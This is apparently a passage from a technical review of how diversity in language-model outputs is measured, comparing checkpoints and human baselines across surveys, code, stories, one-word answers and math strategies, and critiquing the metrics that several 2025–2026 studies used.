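Comparisons between checkpoints take an earlier version of the model as the baseline, and they almost always find a fall. With human answers as the baseline, the error can go the other way. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, published in September 2026, compare how often two random answers to the same prompt coincide. If the model gives answer $a$ with probability $q(a)$ and people give it with probability $p(a)$, their collision ratio is

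$$R=\frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}.$$

If people split 80:20 on a question, two people picked at random agree 68% of the time. If a model's answers split 95:5, two of them agree 90.5% of the time, so $R$ is 90.5/68, or 1.33, and the model is too uniform. A model whose answers split 50:50 has an $R$ of 0.74 and is too varied (over-dispersion).

One study tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a survey question. For three of the models, the median ratio was between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey. For the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, it was between 0.99 and 1.10, close to the human level of 1.

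A model that reversed the 80:20 split would also score 1, so a ratio of 1 doesn't show that a model's answers match people's. Skobelev and colleagues also compared the full distributions. On a typical question, at least 32% of the model's probability would have to move to other options to match the human shares. This was true for every model and survey, including Qwen3.5-2B, which had about the right amount of variety.

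Some models were over-dispersed in programming. The researchers drew 32 Python programs per problem from each model and compared their structure with programs people had submitted to coding contests. Because whole programs rarely match exactly, the ratio used average structural similarity instead of exact matches. The median ratios were 1.04 and 1.64 for the Gemma models and 0.74 and 0.84 for the Qwen models, which means the Qwen programs were more varied than the human ones.

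This extra variety may not be useful. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, but the models' programs only had to be readable as Python, and just 43% of one Qwen model's output and 13.5% of the other's were. The models also ran with different default settings, and only one Qwen model wrote out its reasoning by default. The result shows that a tuned model can score as more varied than people, but not that it can solve a problem in more ways. Treating every rise in diversity as an improvement would reward both Qwen models for moving away from the human target.

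Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every median ratio came within 10% of 1. On the full set of programs, the two Qwen ratios rose to 0.92 and 1.00, and the higher Gemma ratio fell from 1.64 to 0.97. Small amounts of data could first move a ratio further from 1. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to as high as 2.22 before it recovered.

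SFT therefore has no fixed effect on diversity. It trains a model to match the distribution of its examples, and Skobelev and colleagues prove that the model's and the target's collision probabilities differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$. As the model gets closer to its training data, its diversity must approach that of the data. Training on answers from thousands of people can therefore make an overly uniform model more varied, while training on answers from two related models, as in the Think line, can reduce diversity more than any other stage.

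## Scoring the same answers with different instruments

Some researchers have scored the same answers in several ways, rather than using one metric to compare checkpoints. Their conclusions often depended on choices they made before computing any scores: whether to count bad answers, how similar two answers had to be to count as the same, and whether to compare different models with each other.

### Counting only the programs that run

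Shypula and colleagues designed a test for the objection that base models get credit for nonsense. They took 108 problems from programming contests and deleted the actual question. Each remaining prompt describes an input, such as a list of tuples of four real numbers, and asks for a function that processes it, without specifying what the function should compute. For each task they drew 32 programs from a model and applied their rules for validity and sameness, which exclude programs that crash and match the rest by their outputs. Effective semantic diversity is

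$$\frac{\text{number of different behaviours among the valid programs}}{\text{number of programs drawn}}.$$

Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. Eight of the base model's programs run, and all behave differently. Sixteen of the tuned model's programs run, with 12 different behaviours among them. Dividing the number of different behaviours by the number of programs written gives the base model 8/32 = 0.25 and the tuned model 12/32 = 0.375. The tuned model scores higher even though only its working programs include duplicates.

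The real comparison used small and large base models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. It also included Meta's tuned versions and the open Tulu versions, which have separate checkpoints for SFT and later stages. Each model answered under three prompt formats. The table gives the change in each score as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The averages are over combinations of model and prompt format, so $d$ reflects how consistently a score moved across them. It doesn't measure how many programs were gained or lost.

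| Change of model | Effective semantic diversity | Distance from a neural code model |
|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | +1.36 | −0.42 |
| Base to DPO | +1.10 | −2.37 |
| Base to reinforcement learning | +1.54 | −2.12 |
| SFT to DPO | +0.39 | −1.52 |
| SFT to reinforcement learning | +2.49 | −2.29 |
| SFT to reinforcement learning, valid programs only | −3.12 | −2.25 |

Base models rank as the most varied on the ordinary distance metric but last on effective diversity. The case for preference tuning is weak at the step from SFT to DPO, where the gain in effective diversity isn't statistically significant ($p=0.27$).

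In the last row, the diversity score is the share of pairs of valid programs that behave differently. Shypula and colleagues switched formulas here because the fraction of unique programs tends to fall as a set grows, which would penalise a model for writing more programs that run. The comparison covers nine pairs, from three tuned models under three prompt formats. Its $p$-value of 0.004 is the smallest this test can produce with nine pairs, as is the $p$-value in the row above, so in all nine cases effective diversity rose and the valid programs became more alike.

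Both results are correct. Tuning made working programs more repetitive, but someone who generates 32 programs and keeps the ones that run will still get more distinct programs from the tuned model. That advantage depends on how many programs are sampled. If sampling takes little compute and failures can be discarded automatically, someone could draw 64 programs from the base model in the example and get about 16 valid ones. If few of them were duplicates, that would be more than the tuned model's 12.

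Neither result shows whether tuning eliminated a kind of program. Suppose 10% of a base model's programs compute an average, 10% compute a maximum and 80% crash. After tuning, 70% compute an average, 10% compute a maximum and 20% crash. Two random valid programs now differ 22% of the time instead of 50%, but a user is still as likely to get a maximum, so the model meets the certificate condition. If maximums had instead dropped to 2% and averages had risen to 78%, the valid-only score would also have fallen, but the model would have failed the condition. The correct-answer split on Olmo 3 has the same limitation.

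The test for validity is also lenient. A function that always returns 1 and another that always returns 2 would count as two valid, distinct programs. A stricter test of usefulness might change the ranking in either direction.

From SFT to the preference-tuned models as a group, valid programs became clearly more alike in behaviour, but neither their word sequences nor their syntax changed significantly. A developer who filtered out the broken programs and then computed an n-gram score would have missed this narrowing.

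### How much weight a good story gets

For 100 creative writing prompts, Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories. The effective diversity of a pair is

$$v_i\,v_j\,(1-\text{similarity}_{ij}),$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the quality ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the Llama 3.1 8B base model and its Tulu 3 versions, with no example stories in the prompt and all scores multiplied by 100.

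| Version | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity | Word-sequence diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 | 96.4 |
| SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 | 98.5 |
| DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 | 98.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 99.1 |

Between SFT and the final model, the judge's diversity score fell by more than half, but effective diversity hardly moved because its formula counts quality twice. The SFT model gets roughly 0.59² × 0.60 = 0.21 and the final model 0.91² × 0.25 = 0.21. If the formula multiplied by quality only once, the SFT model would score about 0.35 and the final model about 0.23. Whether tuning did any harm here therefore depends on a choice about how much a better story compensates for a more similar one.

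The paper's summary for stories doesn't match its raw scores. The summary reports a large gain in effective diversity from SFT to reinforcement learning ($d=2.76$, $p=0.008$), but in the appendix the reinforcement learning model scores higher in only four of the nine comparisons. Meta's own tuned models score below their base models in ten of twelve comparisons. Most Tulu versions score above their base models, but nearly all of that gain was already there after SFT. The claim that preference tuning adds effective diversity therefore has reasonable support for programs and little for stories.

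### When ten answers count as one

After filtering answers for quality, researchers must decide which of the remaining answers are the same. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) shows how much this decision matters. Liu sampled ten answers of up to 40 tokens each from the tuned model Qwen3-14B for each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA.

One grouping rule compares spelling, merging two answers if the two-character sequences they share make up at least 40% of all the sequences that appear in either. This rule put all ten answers in a single group for 40% of questions. Grouping the same answers by embedding similarity, with a cosine threshold of 0.85, did so for 79%. The gap comes from 322 questions whose answers formed an average of 3.3 groups by spelling but one by embedding.

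Liu concludes that the model rephrases one meaning and that the spelling rule understates the problem, but the paper's test of a stricter rule complicates this. On the first 200 questions, Liu also grouped answers by mutual entailment, the rule that semantic entropy normally uses. This put all the answers in one group for only 6% to 9% of questions, depending on the classifier, while the spelling rule did so for 28.5% of the same questions. In a further check on 30 questions whose answers the embeddings had merged into one group, an average of only 19% of answer pairs entailed each other.

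Entailment can be too strict, as with the BSkyB launch dates. Two answers that both say swallowed watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body fail the test if each adds a detail that the other lacks. Embeddings can be too loose and merge answers that share a topic but disagree. The same model looks badly collapsed or mostly intact, depending on the rule. Liu inspected examples but had no answers grouped by people to show which rule comes closest to human judgment.

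The contrast is even sharper for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The spelling rule put all the answers in one group for 1% of 200 questions, while two embedding models did so for 78% and 92% of a 50-question subset. The two embedding models' group counts for each question were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.03$), although Liu takes their high rates as independent confirmation of each other. Most questions had only one group, which leaves little variation to correlate, but two instruments that detect the same property should still tend to agree on which questions have it.

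The threshold also matters, but the paper's figures don't show how much. In one experiment, the share of questions whose answers form a single group rises from 60% to 92% as the embedding threshold goes from 0.80 to 0.90. In another, it falls from 94% to 14%. A stricter threshold can only split groups, so the rise in the first experiment must come from an error or a different definition.

### Training recipes and token entropy

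With the spelling rule held fixed, Liu compared base and tuned models on the first 200 questions.

| Model | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B, after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B, after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
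| Llama-3.1-8B, after SFT (Tulu 3) | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after SFT, DPO and RLVR (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Tuning cut Qwen's answers from about nine groups to fewer than four, while Tulu 3's answers formed about as many groups as its base model's. A developer therefore can't infer a collapse from preference tuning alone, or infer from Tulu's result that another recipe is safe. The comparison doesn't show which part of a recipe matters, because the models differ in data, size and training methods. It also doesn't check whether the base models' nine groups were all reasonable answers.

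Liu names DPO as the main cause because the share of questions whose answers form a single group rises more during DPO than during SFT. In the Zephyr models, DPO raises the count from three questions to eight. But the average number of groups in the same answers fell by about as much during SFT (0.65) as during DPO (0.62).

Answer length has an even larger effect. In a 50-question test, Qwen's single-group rate was 32% with a limit of 40 tokens, 10% with 100 tokens and 8% (four questions) with 200. Liu acknowledges that part of the drop is mechanical, because longer texts have more ways to differ in spelling.

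Liu also measured token entropy, the uncertainty of the model's choice of each next token, averaged over an answer. In the Zephyr models it fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so the final model kept 66% of the original. Its whole answers converged only a little, since it kept 87% of the entropy over groups of answers, which fell from 2.170 to 1.897 nats. Liu stresses that whole answers converged while token entropy remained. Tuned Qwen fits that description better, since it has only 39% of its base model's entropy over groups, but the paper doesn't report token entropy for that base model.

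The two entropies can diverge because they measure different choices. A model that splits its probability between "starts" and "begins", or between "large" and "big", has high token entropy even if every answer makes the same point. Conversely, if a 40-token answer opens with "Yes" or "No" at even odds and the first token determines all the others, token entropy averages only 0.693/40 = 0.017 nats, although half the answers say yes and half say no. Token entropy therefore can't show whether a model kept or lost its range.

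### When a single answer is the right number

When a question has one right answer, a user should want all ten answers to give it. The number of groups can fall because a model dropped a mistake, as with the wrong guess "London" in the earlier example. Asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, the tuned model sometimes answered "The British are coming!", a popular misquotation, and sometimes "The Regulars are coming out", which has historical support. Removing the misquotation would improve the model and leave one group, giving a semantic entropy of zero. Ten identical answers to "Should voting be compulsory?" would also give zero, but the model would be omitting acceptable answers to a question on which informed people disagree.

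TruthfulQA consists of factual questions, so neither 40% nor 79% estimates lost viewpoints. Liu is instead concerned that semantic entropy, which was meant to warn users when a model is guessing, fails to do so if the model repeats one wrong answer ten times. A judge model marked only about 55% of the answers to these questions as correct, so this is a common problem. On questions with a single group, semantic entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Token entropy does only a little better, ranking a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

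### Answers that different models share

All of these scores describe one model at a time. Imagine ten models that each name the same tree whenever anyone asks for a tree. If they all say "oak", a person who consults all ten gets one answer. If each has a different favourite, that person gets ten. The variety within each model is zero in both cases. Entropy splits into exactly these parts:

$$H(A)=H(A\mid M)+I(A;M).$$

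$H(A)$ is the entropy of the answers pooled over all models, $H(A\mid M)$ is the average entropy within a model, and $I(A;M)$ measures how much the answers depend on which model gave them. In the example, $I(A;M)$ is 0 if every model answers "oak" and $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats if each model gives a different answer. A score for a single model contains no information about $I(A;M)$.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of agreement in answers to 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3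 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

For each request, Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. If each model had a distinct kind of answer, all 50 would come from one model.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) rescored many of the original answers. They object mainly to the 0.8 threshold, which looks extreme next to the typical similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated requests. Jiang and colleagues now describe pairs of unrelated answers only as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline. A fairer comparison uses two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity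 of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model identified the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded the similarity threshold of 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to add variety. That is still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the rescoring reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. The rescoring also shows that a similarity of 0.8 doesn't establish that two answers share an idea.

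Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 models if the answers carried no trace of which model wrote them. They actually came from eight, which is between that number and the minimum of one. Nobody has measured what 25 varied writers would produce, so we can't tell from the eight how much of the agreement is excessive.

Counting clusters gave even less stable results. Jiang and colleagues illustrated their finding with metaphors about time, which formed two visible regions in a flattened plot of the embeddings, one around "time is a river" and one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues applied other methods to 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models. One clustering algorithm found four clusters, another found five, and a third found 42 or 44, depending on the number of embedding dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues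 also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. By these labels, the answers were more concentrated on one idea than "two clusters" suggests, but they also included a long tail of rare ideas that the plot doesn't show.

Labelling still requires judgement. In a new set of 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, the effective number of comparisons was 6.2, but it fell to 1.9 after excluding 132 answers that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Whether those lists show range depends on whether the user wanted one metaphor or a choice, which no formula can determine.

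Embedding scores and idea counts also diverged when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request. Telling the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how many embedding dimensions the pooled answers used, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which wasn't a significant change. The labelling model failed to classify about twice as many answers as before, so it may have missed some new ideas. Even so, a threefold rise in an embedding score is poor evidence that the number of ideas tripled.

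People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that favour the comparison might be accurately copying a human habit. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some in a small pilot but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The original study also left base models to future work, so its results can't show how much of the agreement comes from preference tuning.

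### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh's census asks for a single word ("Name a tree.") in 96 categories, eight times per model. It uses no embeddings and counts two answers as the same only if the words match after minor clean-up. Across the 105 models, 95% of answers to the tree question were "oak" and 95% of answers to the tool question were "hammer". In 28 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. When asked to "pick a word" with no category, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

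The census scores a model by how rare its answers are among the other models. An answer that makes up a share $p$ of the other models' answers scores $-\log_2 p$ bits, with a small correction for answers that no other model gave. Average scores ranged from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Microsoft's Phi-4.

This score doesn't always match how much a model varies its own answers. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs. A within-model metric would give those answers zero for diversity, even though most other models didn't offer them. WizardLM-2, by contrast, gave many different answers at normal settings and scored 3.04 bits, but its score fell to 0.94, the lowest of any model, when Parikh set the temperature to zero. Its variety came from sampling less likely words, and its most likely answers were the same as other models'.

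An outside auditor measures a model together with its provider's settings. For 47 of the 105 models, requesting a temperature of zero did not change the spread of answers. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning at its default setting than with it off.

Unlike the Hivemind study, the census has a human comparison. Psychologists had asked American students to list members of various categories, 20 of which also appear in the census. On average, the most common answer made up 36% of the students' first responses and 69% of the models' answers. When listing trees, 31% of the students named "oak" first. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, where 66% of the students named their own.

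Pooling eight answers from each model differs slightly from taking one from each person, so Parikh also gave every model a single vote in the 14 categories with complete human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The students' answers date from around 2004 and came from one country, so a broader population would probably be more varied. If chatbots all answer "oak", the loss appears only across many users, or when one user asks several chatbots in search of a different idea.

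The census also tested open checkpoints, and its results conflict with Liu's emphasis on DPO. The average surprise of OLMo 3.1 32B's answers fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after SFT, 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after reinforcement learning. OLMo's answers moved towards those of other models mostly during SFT. The Tulu 3 models' average surprise fell from 8.69 to 5.62 bits during SFT, then their answers moved slightly away from those of other models in the later stages. OLMo's base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts. The word was the most common answer after SFT, at 14%, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

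Part of the change from base to SFT comes from learning to answer the question at all. To separate this from a change in preference, Parikh measured the probabilities that each base model assigned to the most popular answers in each category (about six answers on average). The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. The OLMo model ranked it first in 68% of categories both before and after SFT, but the share of probability on that answer rose from 44% to 58%. At least in this model, SFT strengthened a preference that pretraining had already created.

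## Comparisons with human stories and human solution methods

Comparing checkpoints showed that Olmo 3's answers became more alike, but not which kinds of answer had disappeared. Human answers to the same task can help, because they show which options exist. If people solve a problem in five ways and a model finds three of them, an auditor can name the other two. The census of one-word answers used students' lists in this way, and opinion surveys can do the same for viewpoints.

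A gap in diversity between people and a tuned model may have existed before preference tuning. Attributing the gap to tuning requires checkpoints from before tuning as well as human answers, and few studies have both.

### Four checkpoints continue the same stories

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, collected 3,353 stories. Of these, 3,023 came from *The New Yorker*, a magazine known for literary fiction. Another 230 came from Tell Me A Story, a collection written by recruited writers in workshops, and 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can post. They cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model then wrote five continuations of each opening, and the rest of the original story served as the human continuation.

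The first of their three measures is how unevenly a story changes topic. The distance between the embeddings of neighbouring sentences gives the size of each shift, and unevenness is the standard deviation of these shifts divided by their mean. A story that lingers on a subject and then jumps scores high. A passage with shifts of 0.8, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.4 scores 0.27, while one with shifts of 1.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.2 has the same mean but scores 0.09.

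The second measure is emotion. A classifier gives each sentence one of 28 labels, and the main analysis tracks conflict (such as anger or disgust), surprise and curiosity, and neutral sentences. The third is style, measured with embeddings trained to reflect how a text is written rather than what it is about. Li and colleagues report how much style varies between stories, relative to human continuations, and how far the model's styles are from human ones. The distance compares how similar sentences are within each group with how similar they are across groups, and is about zero if the two groups have the same distribution.

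These are the results for *The New Yorker* stories:

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Conflict sentences | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Style variance, relative to human | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
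| Distance from human style | – | 0.245 | 0.406 | 0.532 | 0.516 |

The final model's topic shifts were 22% less uneven than the human ones, and about a third of that drop came between SFT and DPO. In one workshop story, for example, the characters are drinking in a pub before an election, and the human writer jumps straight from that evening to election day. The tuned model's version stays in the pub while the characters plan a street dance. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), a study of characters in short stories, likewise reports that language models tend to tie up loose ends. Smoother stories aren't necessarily worse, and Li and colleagues didn't ask readers which they preferred.

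The emotion results show why a human reference matters. The combined share of conflict and surprise sentences fell from 79% in the base model to 37% after SFT, which would look like a heavy loss without the human share of 41% for comparison. The combined share was close to the human one partly because two errors offset each other. The SFT model wrote half as many conflict sentences as people did, but more that expressed surprise or curiosity. After DPO, conflict and surprise were both well below human levels, while fear and sadness became slightly more common than in the human text, so the model did not lose every kind of emotion.

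The paper says that the final model ended further from human levels than the base model on all three emotion measures, but its figures support this only for neutral sentences. Conflict, for example, ended closer to the human level, going from 27 percentage points too high in the base model to 12 points too low in the final one. The classifier agreed with the reference label on only 66% of test sentences. Li and colleagues argue that such errors can only shrink the gap between human and model text, because the same classifier labelled both. This argument assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on human and model text, but its test set contained only published prose.

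### How much of the change came from the prompt

The base model received only the opening of each story. The tuned models received it inside a chat template, with an instruction to continue in the same tone, style and narrative voice. To estimate the effect of this difference, Li and colleagues gave the base model the instruction as plain text.

For *The New Yorker* stories, the instruction alone cut the base model's style variance from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70, and SFT lowered it further to 0.52. (These figures come from a separate calculation and differ from those in the table.) Most of the apparent collapse in style between the base model and SFT therefore came from the prompt. The prompt had no such effect for the other two sources.

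The unevenness of topic shifts moved the other way. With the instruction, the base model scored 0.100, almost the same as the human 0.101, while the final model scored 0.079, so the prompt doesn't explain the final model's more even shifts. SFT and DPO used the same format, so the prompt also can't explain differences between them, such as the drop in style variance from 0.52 after SFT to 0.34 after DPO in this calculation. The control doesn't test whether the chat template itself has an effect.

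The base model's style variance is a poor target because its sentences averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 in the human text, and the sampling temperature of 1.2 makes rambling more likely.

### Changes that a pooled embedding score would miss

A developer might instead pool the sentence embeddings and report their average distance or variance, but such a score ignores sentence order. Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each continuation 200 times and found that unevenness in the human text fell by 0.023, to about 0.081, which is the score the final model got without shuffling. Shuffling doesn't change the distance between any two sentences, so mean pairwise distance, embedding variance and the Vendi Score would stay the same and miss a loss as large as the one that followed post-training.

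Averaging only the distances between neighbouring sentences would not help either. That average was slightly higher in the final model's text (1.167) than in the human text (1.133). The standard deviation of the distances fell from 0.117 to 0.095, but an average does not show that change.

Style variance can mislead in a different way. After SFT it was 84% of the human level, which a developer could present as nearly human variety, but the distance from human style had grown from 0.245 to 0.406. As with the collision ratio, a near-human amount of variety didn't mean that the model's writing matched human writing.

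The researchers also compared the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote for the same opening, which avoids comparing one model with thousands of authors. After SFT, style variance was 0.83 times the base model's, but the average distance between continuations was 1.14 times the base model's. Variety therefore fell by one measure and rose by the other, although both were calculated from the same vectors. Variance squares the distances, which gives a few extreme samples more weight. After DPO, both measures were lower, at 0.37 and 0.73 times the base model's values.

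### One style for three kinds of story

People wrote quite differently in the three sources. The largest distance in style between any two sources was 0.61 for human continuations and 0.01 for the final model's, or 98% smaller. The model's gap between sources was also 81% smaller in emotion and 62% smaller in unevenness. Since the prompt asked the model to keep the story's style, it seems to have lost steerable range as well as default range.

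Much of the convergence happened during preference tuning. After SFT, the share of conflict and surprise sentences differed by about 12 percentage points between the highest and lowest source, compared with 18 for human text. After DPO, the difference was under 4 points. The SFT model's unevenness varied between sources at least as much as that of human text, and most of this variation also disappeared after DPO. Both checkpoints received the same instructions, so this is better evidence about preference tuning than any comparison with the base model, but it comes from a single model trained on one set of preference data.

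The choice of human baseline can reverse the conclusion. Between the base model and the final one, the distance from *The New Yorker*'s style doubled, but the distance from the workshop stories' style fell from 0.088 to 0.018. A developer who used only the workshop stories could report that post-training had made the model's style more human.

Li and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of three other models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Unevenness and the share of conflict and surprise sentences fell in every combination of model and source, though some of the drops were tiny. But Llama's style variance on the workshop and website stories rose after tuning, so the stylistic narrowing in OLMo may not generalise.

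### Closer to a human story than another person's story

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) studied plots in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, along with pairs of human stories posted within fifteen minutes of each other, so that one author was unlikely to have copied the other. Ten models wrote two stories per prompt. The test is to pick which of two candidate stories has a narrative more similar to that of a reference story.

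Two annotators agreed on 86 of 100 such comparisons. For the full set, the researchers had GPT-5 break each story into themes, actions and outcomes, then compared embeddings of these summaries. The results matched the annotators' judgments 82% of the time. When the reference was a human story, a second human story won 30.8% of its comparisons. When the reference was a model's story, a second story by the same model won between 80% and 90% for most of the larger models.

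When annotators judged whether a human story or a model's story was closer to another human story, they chose the model's story 73% of the time, although there were only 11 comparisons. A model that always wrote a typical story would do well on this test, because its story would be fairly close to everyone's. High similarity to individual human stories is therefore not evidence that a model's stories are as varied as human stories.

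These percentages depend on which models are in the pool. With GPT-5 as the judge, human stories won 6.8% of their comparisons against a pool of four leading models but 50% against three small OLMo checkpoints. The study includes no base model because OLMo's base model failed to write coherent stories of the right length. Without one, the study can't show how much of the similarity came from tuning.

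### Elias in the lighthouse

Comparison with human stories can also show that models overuse particular details. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving four models simple requests such as "Write a story." At least one of just eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51%, "keeper" in 48% and the name Elias in 26.5%. Among 272,600 human stories from the same Reddit forum, 0.09% mentioned a lighthouse and 0.02% mentioned an Elias.

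This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The Reddit writers were responding to specific prompts, and the researchers chose the eleven words because models used them often. People asked only for "a story" would have favourites too, but it is implausible that half of their stories would include a lighthouse.

The table shows how often four of the words occurred per million words, with a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels for comparison.

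| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B Think | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

The most common name differs by model, but the lighthouse appears in stories from all four. Pooling the stories would make the names look more varied than they are for someone who uses only one model. Even in Gemini's stories, "Elias" makes up only about 1% of the words, so giving every hero a different name would leave a score based on word counts almost unchanged.

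Hamilton and Mimno then searched OLMo 3's public training data for a source. The eleven words were rare in the pretraining data. The post-training data contained 78,958 stories, and about 3,000 of them used at least one of the words. The share of stories that did so was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO preference data, and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

This study's evidence that the recurring details come from preference data is weaker than Li and colleagues suggest when they cite it. The preference data has a higher proportion of stories with these details, but the SFT data has almost four times as many (2,092 against 548). Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected answer mentions a lighthouse too, DPO does little to make lighthouses more likely. The study didn't compare stories from successive checkpoints or retrain a model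 without the suspect examples.

Copying the average frequency in the data can't explain the result either, because OLMo used "Elara" about 60 times as often as the stories in its post-training data did. Preference tuning could produce such a jump. By the formula for the training optimum, a name that appears in 1% of a reference model's stories would rise to half of them if those stories scored $4.6\beta$ higher, which is only 0.23 units of reward at $\beta=0.05$. A simpler possibility is that the model learned what to write when nobody specifies a character. Many of the training stories were fan fiction, with characters that already had names, and the few that answered an open request may have used "Elara" far more often than the average. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may also steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, but they leave the cause open.

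### Eighty problems and 217 ways to solve them

In mathematics, a human reference can be a list of methods. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 80 problems from American school competitions and collected solutions from the Art of Problem Solving, an online community. They grouped solutions that share the same decisive step into 217 strategy families, an average of 2.7 per problem. Solutions that differ only in notation or wording belong to the same family, a rule close to the distinction between approach and surface in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026).

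One of the problems asks how many different towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out. The direct method splits the count by the colour of the missing cube:

$$\frac{8!}{1!\,3!\,4!}+\frac{8!}{2!\,2!\,4!}+\frac{8!}{2!\,3!\,3!}=280+420+560=1260.$$

The other method puts the leftover cube back on top. Every tower of eight then becomes exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, and removing the top cube recovers the tower. The answer is the number of arrangements of nine:

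$$\frac{9!}{2!\,3!\,4!}=1260.$$

Both solutions use factorials and reach the same number, but the second depends on an insight that the first doesn't need. Deciding which solutions belong together takes judgement. For example, GPT-5.4 started from all 6,561 ways to colour eight cubes and subtracted those that used too many of one colour. The coders placed this in the same family as the first method, but another reader might count it as a third method.

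Four leading models of early 2026 solved between 95% and 100% of the problems when asked for one solution. Yang and colleagues then asked each model, once per problem, to give multiple distinct strategies.

| Model | Accuracy, one solution | Valid strategies | On the human list | Not on the human list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 184 | 150 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.8% | 152 | 128 | 24 |
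| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 151 | 130 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 110 | 100 | 10 |

Gemini found 184 strategies, 85% as many as the humans, but these include only 69% of the strategies on the human list. A simple count can hide missing answers when there are new ones, as in the compulsory-voting example. Together, the four models found 175 of the 217 human strategies, including 36 of 37 in algebra but only 38 of 53 in geometry.

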